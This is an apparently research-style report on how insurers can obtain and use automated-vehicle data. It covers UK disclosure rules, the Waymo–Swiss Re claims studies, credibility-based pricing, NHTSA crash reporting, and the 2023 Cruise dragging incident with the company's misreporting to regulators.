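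In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport again accepted recommendation 74 and wrote that it "will consider mandating" disclosure where necessary. It was also considering a 39-month retention rule, limited to the data insurers need to investigate claims. In a statement to Parliament announcing the call for evidence, the department said that insurers "will need timestamp data" to determine liability, but it was less definite about how to ensure they get it.

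The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026. Five days later, the transport minister Lord Hendy said in a written answer that the responses would support a future consultation on the proposed regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Motor Insurance*, 2026). In June the consultation's web page still had no response from the Department for Transport. The department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for secondary legislation. Ministers have accepted the principle of a duty to disclose but have not yet created one.

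Vehicles in the pilot scheme may carry passengers before then. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), the department can require a pilot operator to sign an agreement on the use and disclosure of non-personal data, and can revoke the vehicle's special order if the operator breaks the agreement. But a record of who was driving a car at a given moment will often be personal data, which such an agreement would not cover. Section 88, in force since May 2026, could fill that gap if officials choose to include insurers in the permits.

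### The case for access and the case for limits

Insurers complained mainly about timing. NFU Mutual, a British insurer, told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that court rules set strict deadlines for responding to injury claims, with cost penalties for missing them. Without a right to the data, an insurer might have to accept or deny liability before it knew who was driving. Direct Line Group expected insurers to seek court orders for the data, which would add delay and cost. Other insurers worried that drivers would fraudulently blame the car for their own mistakes, and that manufacturers would favour their own insurance partners.

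The ABI has written a specification based on these complaints. It wants the data on the day of the request or the next, in a standard format that a claims handler can read without an expert. The record should cover the period from 30 seconds before the crash to 15 seconds after, and stay available for three years and four months. The ABI prefers cloud storage because a bad crash could destroy the vehicle's own copy.

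Thatcham Research, a centre funded by motor insurers, considers this access essential. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Insurance Times (2026) that claims handling was "not going to work" as things stood, because no rule requires companies to give insurers the data. He feared that an insurer might ask an operator for the data only after it had expired, or receive a file in the operator's own format and be unable to interpret it.

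Manufacturers generally accept that insurers need to know whether the system was driving. In 2021 the SMMT supported recording location too, subject to privacy safeguards. But it objected to the word "necessary" in the proposed duty because it feared this wording would give insurers "carte blanche" to demand far more data. It preferred the French approach, under which companies hand over only the data strictly necessary to establish whether the system was driving, or the conditions in which a human took back control.

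The Commissions identified a commercial reason for this caution, which was manufacturers' worry that insurers would search the data for evidence to use against them in product liability claims. That would be a legitimate use, given the insurer's right of recovery. A manufacturer allowed to disclose only a single on-or-off entry could help the insurer pay the motorcyclist while making its own liability harder to prove. But a full sensor log may also reveal how the software works, and Polly Sayers of the law firm HCR Law expects some manufacturers to refuse access, citing trade secrets. A court or a neutral expert could examine the log without giving the insurer a copy, though that would be slower than the one-day service the ABI wants.

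Consent is another point of disagreement. Stellantis, Renault and the SMMT argued that companies should share data only if the vehicle's owner or registered keeper agrees. The Commissions feared that an owner would refuse if the data showed that she had been driving and was at fault. The ABI adds that the person in the driving seat may be dead, badly injured or uninsured, or may have hired the car. Without a statutory duty, the Department for Transport expects insurers to obtain consent through policy terms. That might work for a policyholder, but the terms would not bind a manufacturer that had not agreed to them.

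Privacy objections are mainly about location data. Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, warned that police could search a database for every vehicle that had been in a particular place. It also noted that GPS fails in underground car parks and that some automated vehicles do not use it. The technology industry body techUK told the Department for Transport in March 2026 that rules going beyond the UN's would deter companies from investing in Britain, but it did not estimate how large the effect would be.

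These responses show what each side wants, and some of their arguments can be checked, such as those about the cost of storing timestamps. But we cannot learn from them how often manufacturers would refuse a reasonable request. No insurer had paid a claim under the 2018 Act when the respondents wrote to the Commissions in 2021. Al-Ani's warning and the SMMT's cost estimate are both predictions by parties whose members or funders would gain if the predictions were believed.

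### Settling a claim and pricing the next policy

Even the full ABI specification would not give insurers enough data to price automated driving. Suppose insurers receive complete records of 20 crashes for each of two car models. One model drove itself for 10 million miles and the other for 40 million, so their crash rates are 2 and 0.5 per million miles. Insurers could not calculate these rates from the crash records, which don't include the total distance each model drove itself.

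The DSSAD could supply some of the missing information. An insurer could add up the time between each "starts driving" entry and the next "stops driving" entry, and use the total hours the system drove as an exposure unit. To compare versions of the software, the insurer would also need to know which version was running. But the disclosure rule under consideration would cover data for investigating claims, so insurers would have no right to the entries from uneventful journeys.

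The Department for Transport recognises that insurers also want data for modelling risk and setting premiums, and has asked for evidence on whether to require it. Insurers have not pressed for such a requirement. The ABI calls underwriting data a "significant albeit separate issue" and leaves it to agreements between individual insurers and manufacturers. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that acts for insurers, told the department that requests beyond liability should follow strict data-minimisation principles, with safeguards such as anonymisation. In a blog post sponsored by the same firm, *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, Allchorne (2026) advised insurers to avoid requests beyond core data sets if possible.

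This may be sensible bargaining, since manufacturers resist broad requests most strongly. But it also means that insurers with private agreements, or those owned by the manufacturer, will be better informed than others. Their prices might reflect the risk well, but outsiders could not check the data behind them. As a public alternative, the ABI suggests that the government's monitoring under the 2024 Act include a neutral database of vehicle performance or an annual review of incident rates for each approved model.

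Insurers of AI agents would face the same problem. The trace of a failed task might explain one loss, but to set a price, insurers also need to know how many similar tasks went well. The agent's developer or operator holds those records.

### Germany's separate rule on data

When Germany legalised automated driving functions in 2017, it added a separate data rule, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, even though it already had compulsory insurance and held the vehicle's keeper strictly liable. The vehicle must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the human and the system, the system asks the human to take over, or the system has a technical fault. If the vehicle is in an accident, the keeper must arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs it to bring, settle or defend a claim.

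The SMMT cited Germany's six-month storage period to argue against three years. But section 63a extends the period to three years if the vehicle was involved in an accident, so for most insurance claims the German rule is close to the one the Commissions proposed. The six-month limit would matter in a case like the motorcyclist's, where the car did not detect the collision and the owner might not hear of a claim until after the data was deleted.

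German law makes the keeper responsible for disclosing the data, even though the keeper may have been driving and have a reason to withhold it. The ABI wants the manufacturer, the ASDE or the operator to have this duty, so that access does not depend on the driver's cooperation. German victims also need the data less, because the keeper owes them compensation whether a person or the system was driving, though after a very serious crash the data can determine which liability ceiling applies.

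The duty to insure did not give insurers access to vehicle data in either Germany or Britain. Germany passed a separate rule on access, but Britain has none, although its insurer's duty has been in force since 2021. Insurers have some bargaining power, because a vehicle that nobody will insure cannot legally use the road. NFU Mutual said that insurers can decline to cover a make whose manufacturer withholds data, but warned that this would leave owners with fewer insurers to choose from. A taxi company insuring a whole fleet might well agree to share its records. A private owner has no such records to offer, and refusing to insure her would put only indirect pressure on the manufacturer. To find out whether bargaining is enough, researchers would need insurers' claim files showing when they requested data, when it arrived, and whether it changed who paid.

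## What claims records show about automated driving

Britain's 2018 Act has not yet produced a claims record, so the best claims evidence on driverless cars comes from the United States. The driverless-taxi company Waymo shared its liability claims with Swiss Re, a reinsurer, which insures other insurers. Staff of the two companies published a comparison with human drivers in 2023, covering 3.9 million driverless miles, and another in December 2024, covering 25.3 million. In both, the driverless cars had far fewer claims per mile than human drivers.

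### What a liability claim counts

Suppose another car rear-ends a Waymo car waiting at a red light. The other driver's insurer pays, and nothing appears on Waymo's liability record. If the Waymo car instead hits a parked van and hurts the person inside, Waymo faces two claims, one for property damage and one for bodily injury.

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, counted claims that had led to a liability payment or probably would. They took any such payment as a sign that the policyholder had at least partly caused the collision. They preferred claims to police reports because drivers often don't report crashes to the police, and a claims adjuster has to decide how much responsibility each side bears.

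Liability claims capture only a small share of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 5.6 federally reported Waymo crashes per million miles, against about 0.43 liability claims in the 2024 study. The two figures come from different years, and the second is the sum of property and injury claims, so it may count some collisions twice. Still, most reported crashes evidently lead to no liability claim against Waymo. An automated car that brakes needlessly could also cause a crash without a claim against its operator, if adjusters put all the blame on the driver behind. A low claims rate is therefore evidence about the harm an operator has to pay for, and only indirect evidence about how often its cars crash.

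### How Swiss Re built the human baseline

Swiss Re's records counted car-years, so it had to convert them into claims per mile. For the 2023 study, it proceeded in four steps:

1. It took property damage and bodily injury claims from 2016 to 2021, a data set of more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles.
2. It kept only cars whose owners lived in the San Francisco and Phoenix zip codes where Waymo operated.
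3. It estimated the annual mileage of each car from government traffic counts and vehicle registrations.
4. It averaged the two cities' claim rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage in each.

The mileage estimate used in the third step affects the claim rate considerably. For example, 1,000 hypothetical cars with 39 claims in a year would have a rate of 3.25 claims per million miles if each car covered 12,000 miles, and 3.9 if each covered 10,000. Di Lillo and colleagues used mileage estimates for each state rather than for each urban area. The state estimates were higher, so they produced a lower claim rate for human drivers.

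The human records also include freeway driving, which the driverless cars mostly avoided, and this probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Freeways tend to have fewer collisions per mile than city streets, so a human baseline limited to the roads Waymo used would probably have been higher. Swiss Re could not calculate one because its records listed the owner's address, not the crash location.

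For the 2024 study, the companies added Los Angeles and Austin, and Swiss Re drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Swiss Re also built a second baseline from cars of model years 2018 to 2021 with driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. Waymo's cars are newer than the average private car, so some of their advantage might come from equipment that any new car has. Comparing them with newer cars removes part of that advantage, although people who buy new cars may also drive differently from people who don't.

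### The 2023 results

The 2023 study covered three modes of driving Waymo's cars. The table gives claims per million miles, with the human baseline in brackets. The baseline varies slightly because Waymo split its miles between the two cities differently in each mode.

| Who was driving | Miles | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated system alone | 3.9 million | 0.78 (3.26) | 0 (1.11) |
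| The system, with a trained supervisor | 35.2 million | 0.17 (3.17) | 0.09 (1.09) |
| A trained Waymo driver | 14.4 million | 2.22 (3.34) | 0.55 (1.01) |

When Waymo announced the results, it wrote that its technology had "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims. The record contained no such claims, but human drivers would have had only about four over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for the driverless rate ran from zero to 0.95 claims per million miles, and at the upper end the true reduction would be only 14%. The property damage figure came from three claims, and its interval ran from a 30% reduction to a 95% reduction.

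Cars with a supervisor had a lower rate of property damage claims than cars without one. The supervisors may have prevented collisions, but the comparison involves only nine claims, six with a supervisor and three without. If the two rates were equal, a split at least this unfavourable to the driverless cars would occur about one time in twenty.

The third row shows that Waymo's own drivers, at the wheel of the same cars, had a third fewer property damage claims than private motorists. They were trained employees working under strict safety rules, whereas private motorists include teenagers and drunk drivers. The driverless cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than private motorists and about 65% fewer than Waymo's drivers. The second comparison is arguably more relevant to a taxi company choosing between software and professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless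 Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers for a similar reason.

### The 2024 results

The second study had more than six times the driverless mileage. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the number of claims and the number expected from the general driving population. The table's expected figures for newer cars are approximate because they are derived from Waymo's published percentage reductions.

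| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo claims in 25.3 million miles | 9 | 2 |
| Expected from all human drivers | 78 | 26 |
| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| Expected from drivers of newer cars | about 64 | about 20 |
| Reduction | 86% | 90% |

Newer cars account for only a small part of the gap. Their drivers would have had about 14 fewer property damage claims than drivers in general, while Waymo had 69 fewer.

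Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. The authors counted them, a cautious choice because either might have closed without payment. But an injured person may take months to make a claim, so a recent record can be missing some. In 2023 Di Lillo and colleagues argued that late claims were less likely for Waymo than for private motorists because Waymo's cars detect collisions promptly. But they counted claims only up to 1 August 2023, the last day of driving they studied, which left no time for claims from the final weeks to arrive.

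It would take many late claims to overturn the 2024 result. Two more injury claims would have made the reduction 85% instead of 92%. The confidence interval would have reached the human figure of 26 only with a total of about 15 late claims.

### How large the reduction could be

A count of nine claims is partly luck. Assuming claims follow a Poisson process, Waymo would have had a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer if the true expected number were 17.1, and the same chance of nine or more if it were 4.1. If the human baseline of 78 expected claims is exactly right, these exact 95% Poisson limits imply a reduction of between 78% and 95%.

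The confidence limits for a count of two injury claims are 0.24 and 7.2. Compared with the 26 claims expected, that is a reduction of between 72% and 99%. Compared with newer cars, the reduction is roughly 73% to 94% for property damage claims and 64% to 99% for injury claims.

These intervals leave out any error in the baseline, such as a wrong estimate of how far people drive. But even if Swiss Re's property damage baseline were four times too high and its injury baseline three times too high, Waymo's upper limits would still be below the corrected baselines. If Waymo's cars had been as risky as the average human driver, the chance of two or fewer injury claims would have been about two in a billion.

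### Why nine claims show a difference but cannot set a price

Under the classical credibility rule, a record of nine claims has a credibility of √(9/1,082), or 0.09, and a record of two claims has a credibility of 0.04. At its 2024 claim rates, Waymo would need to drive about 3 billion miles to reach full credibility on property damage and nearly 14 billion on bodily injury.

A record can be overwhelming evidence of a reduction and still have almost no credibility, because full credibility requires the insurer to know Waymo's own rate to within 5%. Showing that this rate is below the human one only requires ruling out 78 claims. Waymo had nine, and the margin of error around that count runs from 4.1 to 17.1. Even the upper limit is far below 78, but it is about four times the lower limit, so the estimate is much too imprecise for full credibility.

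That factor matters to an insurer. If the invented fleet drives 5 million miles a year and the average claim is again assumed to cost $6,000, the insurer would expect to pay about $92,500 a year for property damage at the human rate, and between $4,900 and $20,300 at Waymo's rate. Either Waymo figure would justify a large discount. But an insurer that based its premium on the lower figure when the higher one was correct would collect about a quarter of what it paid out.

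Because the record has low credibility, the estimate also depends heavily on what the insurer combines it with. If the insurer uses the average for human drivers and gives Waymo's record a weight of 0.09, it would estimate 2.8 claims per million miles, about eight times what Waymo recorded. The formula assumes that the policyholder belongs to the class whose average is used, but Waymo's record is good evidence that it doesn't belong to the class of human drivers.

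Jang avoids this problem by treating each city as a policyholder and Waymo's four main cities as the class. The data cover 648 crashes reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Jang uses the Bühlmann–Straub formula, Z = m/(m + K), where Z is the weight given to a city's own record, m is the mileage in that city, and K is the mileage at which the city's record and the average get equal weight. K depends on how much the crash rate fluctuates within a city compared with how much it differs between cities. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, more than Waymo drove in any of the cities during the period.

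| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility (Z) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

Austin has the highest crash rate, but its estimate is about the same as San Francisco's because it is mostly the four-city average. Liability claims are about a tenth as common as these crashes, so each city's own record would probably get even less weight in an estimate based on claims.

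### Deaths and other very large claims

Neither study gives the average cost of a claim, so neither yields a pure premium. Di Lillo and colleagues counted each bodily injury claim once, whether it was for a bruised shoulder or a permanent disability. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* advises actuaries to prepare for far fewer claims and higher costs per claim, as cases move from motor liability to product liability.

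The rarest claims may matter most to the price. If an operator is liable for one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the rate at which Americans die on the roads, and each death costs its insurer $10 million, deaths add one cent a mile to the pure premium. Nine property damage claims in 25.3 million miles, the number in the 2024 study, add only a fifth of a cent a mile at $6,000 each. The study covered far too few miles to measure the cost of deaths.

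In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an operator has to drive 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, still cites their paper as an argument for measures other than side-by-side comparison. Waymo's engineers took a similar view when the company's record was short, writing in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that "zero or low event counts only provide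 performance bounds".

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million required. But 275 million is enough only if there have been no deaths, including deaths caused by other drivers, since the human rate includes those too. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Claims records are not much help here, because a death that was entirely another driver's fault may never lead to a claim against Waymo. The human rate is also a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a rough standard for taxis on city streets.

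Driving 275 million miles would show only that the system is no worse than human drivers. If its death rate equaled theirs, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. A system ten times safer would need ten times the distance. Insurers will therefore have to rely on judgment for longer if the cars are safer when they price the most expensive part of the risk.

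### Objections to the studies

Waymo employed three of the 2023 study's six authors, and Swiss Re, its partner since 2022, employed the other three. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid, but both companies would benefit if the public trusted driverless cars. Waymo also supplied its own mileage and claims. In the studies' favour, the authors disclosed their employers and made several choices that favoured human drivers, and Di Lillo and colleagues published a later version of the first study in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024. Claims are harder to hide than near misses, because the other party wants to be paid. Waymo would have had to leave out about 50 property damage claims to make the 2024 result a statistical tie.

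*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) offers some independent support. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund, and had no Waymo authors. It used crash reports instead of claims and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. It too had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, so an outside audit of them would strengthen both kinds of study.

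Selective publication seems a more serious problem than bias in the calculations. An operator with a bad claims record has little reason to publish it. Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison to Waymo because other operators publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to publish it. Di Lillo and colleagues propose that others apply their method to other fleets and regions, but no insurer or rival operator appears to have published a comparable study.

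The closest comparable figure is for Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. An undated presentation by Helen Pan puts its insurance claims at one-fourteenth of the human benchmark over 170 million kilometres. That would be a reduction of 93%, close to Waymo's. But the slide gives neither the number of claims nor the source of the benchmark, and an insurer can't use the figure without the counts. Asia Insurance Review's *Baidu founder Robin Li* (2025) gives the same fraction for Baidu's accident rate, which is a different quantity. The American insurer Lemonade also cites its own data in offering lower rates for Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026), but a human has to supervise that system.

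Waymo also chose where to operate. Matching the baseline by zip code makes the comparison fair for those places, but does not show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Jang tried to forecast crash rates for new cities from how closely they resemble the existing ones in features such as intersections and pedestrian traffic. The 95% interval for Denver runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and for Miami from 0.05 to 11.3. Jang's central forecasts, between 0.7 and 1.2, look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.9. The formula for new cities appears to omit the effect of the software version, which raises the rate about sixfold for the main version in use. Correcting this would raise the forecasts but not make them much more precise.

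Software changes are harder to deal with. Waymo updated its system during the period that each study covers, so the published rates are averages over several versions. Such an average overstates the current risk if the software improved steadily, and it could conceal an update that made the software worse. If an update doubled the rate of property damage claims from the 2024 level, an insurer would need about 25 million miles on the new version, as much as the entire 2024 study covered, for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the change. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and could now cover that distance in six weeks, although the claims would take longer to arrive. A smaller operator might replace the software again before it had enough data. Outsiders cannot compare versions even for Waymo, because about 99% of the crash reports that Jang used carry the same version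 label.

Settlement practice could bias the count in either direction. A company worried about publicity might pay doubtful claims quickly, which would raise its rate. Because its cars record every collision on camera, it might also defeat claims that a private motorist's insurer would pay, which would lower its rate. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, who co-wrote the 2023 study, told NBC Bay Area that there are "many reasons for claims payouts outside of responsibility", though she considers claims a very good metric. Waymo presumably handled claims involving its human drivers in much the same way, with similar recordings, yet those drivers had nearly three times as many property damage claims per mile as the driverless cars. Settlement practice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction, but it could shift the rate insurers would use to set prices.

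### The five conditions applied to Waymo's claims

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defined exposure unit | Met | Miles are easy to define and an auditor could check them, though Waymo reports its own |
| Baseline | Met | Human drivers from the same places, with a separate figure for newer cars |
| Enough comparable losses | Met for the comparison with humans, not for Waymo's own rate | 9 and 2 claims |
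| Known margin of error | Partly met | The intervals cover chance, but not errors in estimated mileage or differences in settlement practice |
| Still holds after an update | Not shown | No published claims rate for each software version |

Waymo and Swiss Re could improve the third result with their existing method. At the 2024 rates, the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026 would have produced about 97 property damage claims and 21 injury claims. That many claims would raise the credibility of the property damage record from 0.09 to 0.30 and narrow its margin of error to about 20% either way. If they also divided the claims and miles by software version, insurers could begin to test the fifth condition. Operators of AI agents could publish claims and task counts too, but would still lack a human baseline for comparison.

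## What crash reports and incident investigations show

Waymo's claims record covers only collisions for which the company probably owed somebody money. Government crash reports and investigations cover more events. American companies must report crashes to the government regardless of fault, and officials can investigate a single event in detail, even if the car hit nothing.

### What American companies have to report

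The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, looks for defects in vehicles after they go on sale and can order recalls, but it does not approve vehicles beforehand. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the order went to 108 companies and included a 24-hour reporting rule.

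The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It sets two deadlines for automated vehicles:

- **Five days after the company learns of the crash**, if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing.
- **The 15th of the following month**, for other crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Below $1,000, the company must still report if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

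The operator of a driverless taxi has to report a crash if the taxi scrapes a parked van and does $600 of damage, but not if the van's driver does the same damage to the taxi while it is parked.

The order applies if the automated system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its system handed control to a human just before the impact. The order also covers a vehicle that contributes to a crash without hitting anything, for example by braking so hard that two cars collide behind it. Companies cannot wait to verify what happened, because a news story, a customer complaint or an insurance claim is enough to start the reporting period. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

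The 2025 amendment reduced the number of reports. Companies previously had to report any property damage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its undercarriage as it turned into a parking lot. According to the Federal Register, the amendment also ended monthly filings from companies with no crashes and most duplicate reports of one crash by several companies. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone. NHTSA also removed the zip code from the form, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare crashes with human driving in the same place.

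A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An underwriter would probably want these fields more than any others.

### Crashes without miles

Automated vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in twelve months, according to the California State Assembly. That number is not enough to judge whether the vehicles are safe, because NHTSA's reporting order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

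Crash reports need a lot of work even when the mileage is available, as shown by the study by Teoh and colleagues, whose crash rate for Waymo supported the claims evidence. The researchers took reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records. They then dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the system was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred, which left 736. They judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting any crash in which an airbag deployed but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

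Only 159 crashes, or 22%, passed this test. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. Waymo's cars had no human driver in 64 of its 89 crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Zoox's 10 crashes would be well above the human rate if its cars had driven 1 million miles and well below it if they had driven 10 million, but the federal data don't show which distance is closer to the actual one.

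Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though on a small sample. The researchers may have misjudged, in either direction, which crashes people would report, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain the overall gap. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 police-reportable driverless crashes instead of 64.

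California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report collisions since 2014, including those with only minor damage. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025 and lists the occasions when a safety driver took over. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of risk because a cautious company may tell its drivers to intervene early.

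The state's newer rules could be more useful to insurers. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), announces regulations that will require companies to report vehicle miles, along with system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. The DMV is phasing in some of the provisions. Once mileage reporting is in force, outsiders should be able to calculate crash rates for several companies, though only in California.

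### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo uses its federal crash reports to publish a running comparison with human drivers. It found that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Crashes avoided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
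| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 | 95% |

Unlike the claims studies, the comparison includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. It also covers far more events, with about 182 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with two injury claims in the 2024 study with Swiss Re. The most serious category still has few crashes, about three for Waymo's cars where human drivers would have had 58. Accounting only for chance, the reduction in that category could be between 85% and 99%.

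Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes. When two human drivers collide, both have contributed miles to the total, so both vehicles have to count. Nationally, the rate is 3.3 vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, and a critic who compared Waymo with the second figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.
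3. It raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo has to divide the reported rate by 0.68.
4. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The fourth step can change the benchmark a good deal. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and drive half their miles in each, so the city average is 4. If a driverless fleet drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

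The correction for unreported crashes is easier to challenge, because it applies a national estimate to a handful of cities, and Waymo acknowledges that local reporting may differ. But removing it would only lower the benchmark to 2.56 and the reduction to 74%. The corrected benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the difference to disappear.

Some of the benefit may come from empty cars, since a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain little of the benefit.

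Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, although the federal order covers them. This keeps the comparison with human drivers consistent, since police data do not count untouched human-driven cars either, but it omits a type of harm that automated cars could plausibly cause more often than people do. Among the main crash types, Waymo's reduction is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. At intersections, it had 15 where human drivers would have had 404.

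Like the claims studies, the comparison pools every version of Waymo's software, and it cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that they belong there because they are part of the traffic its cars replace, which is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis. An insurer pricing the fleet needs Waymo's own crash rate, which varies less between cities than the human rate. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

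Other critics doubt that the results apply elsewhere. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly said it was "unconvinced" that studies from American cities would apply to London's more complex streets. A British insurer would be unwise to base a premium on the American figures alone, though neither objection casts doubt on the figures themselves.

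Teoh and colleagues used their own method and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% in Waymo's study. But both studies depend on Waymo's own reports, and a better benchmark would not reveal anything important that the company might leave out of them.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping.

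The car then moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it would normally pull over to clear the road. It drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her. The staff planned to show the full video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV later wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

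The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a human driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

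In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and Cruise eventually admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

| Date | Who acted | Result |
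|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred |
| December 2024 | General Motors | End of funding for the taxi service |

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Press reports said Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, and General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits and the trust it had built harmed Cruise far more than the fines or the compensation. When General Motors withdrew, it also cited the expense of expanding the service and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason the service ended.

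No insurer is known to have helped uncover the omission. California required Cruise to be able to pay $5 million, which was less than the reported settlement, and Cruise could meet that requirement without buying insurance. Whether an insurer paid part of the settlement is not public. A liability insurer would normally have wanted the full video before settling, but it would have had little reason to send the video to NHTSA because its job is to defend the policyholder. Compulsory insurance could have guaranteed compensation for the victim without requiring anyone to tell the regulator what the car had done.

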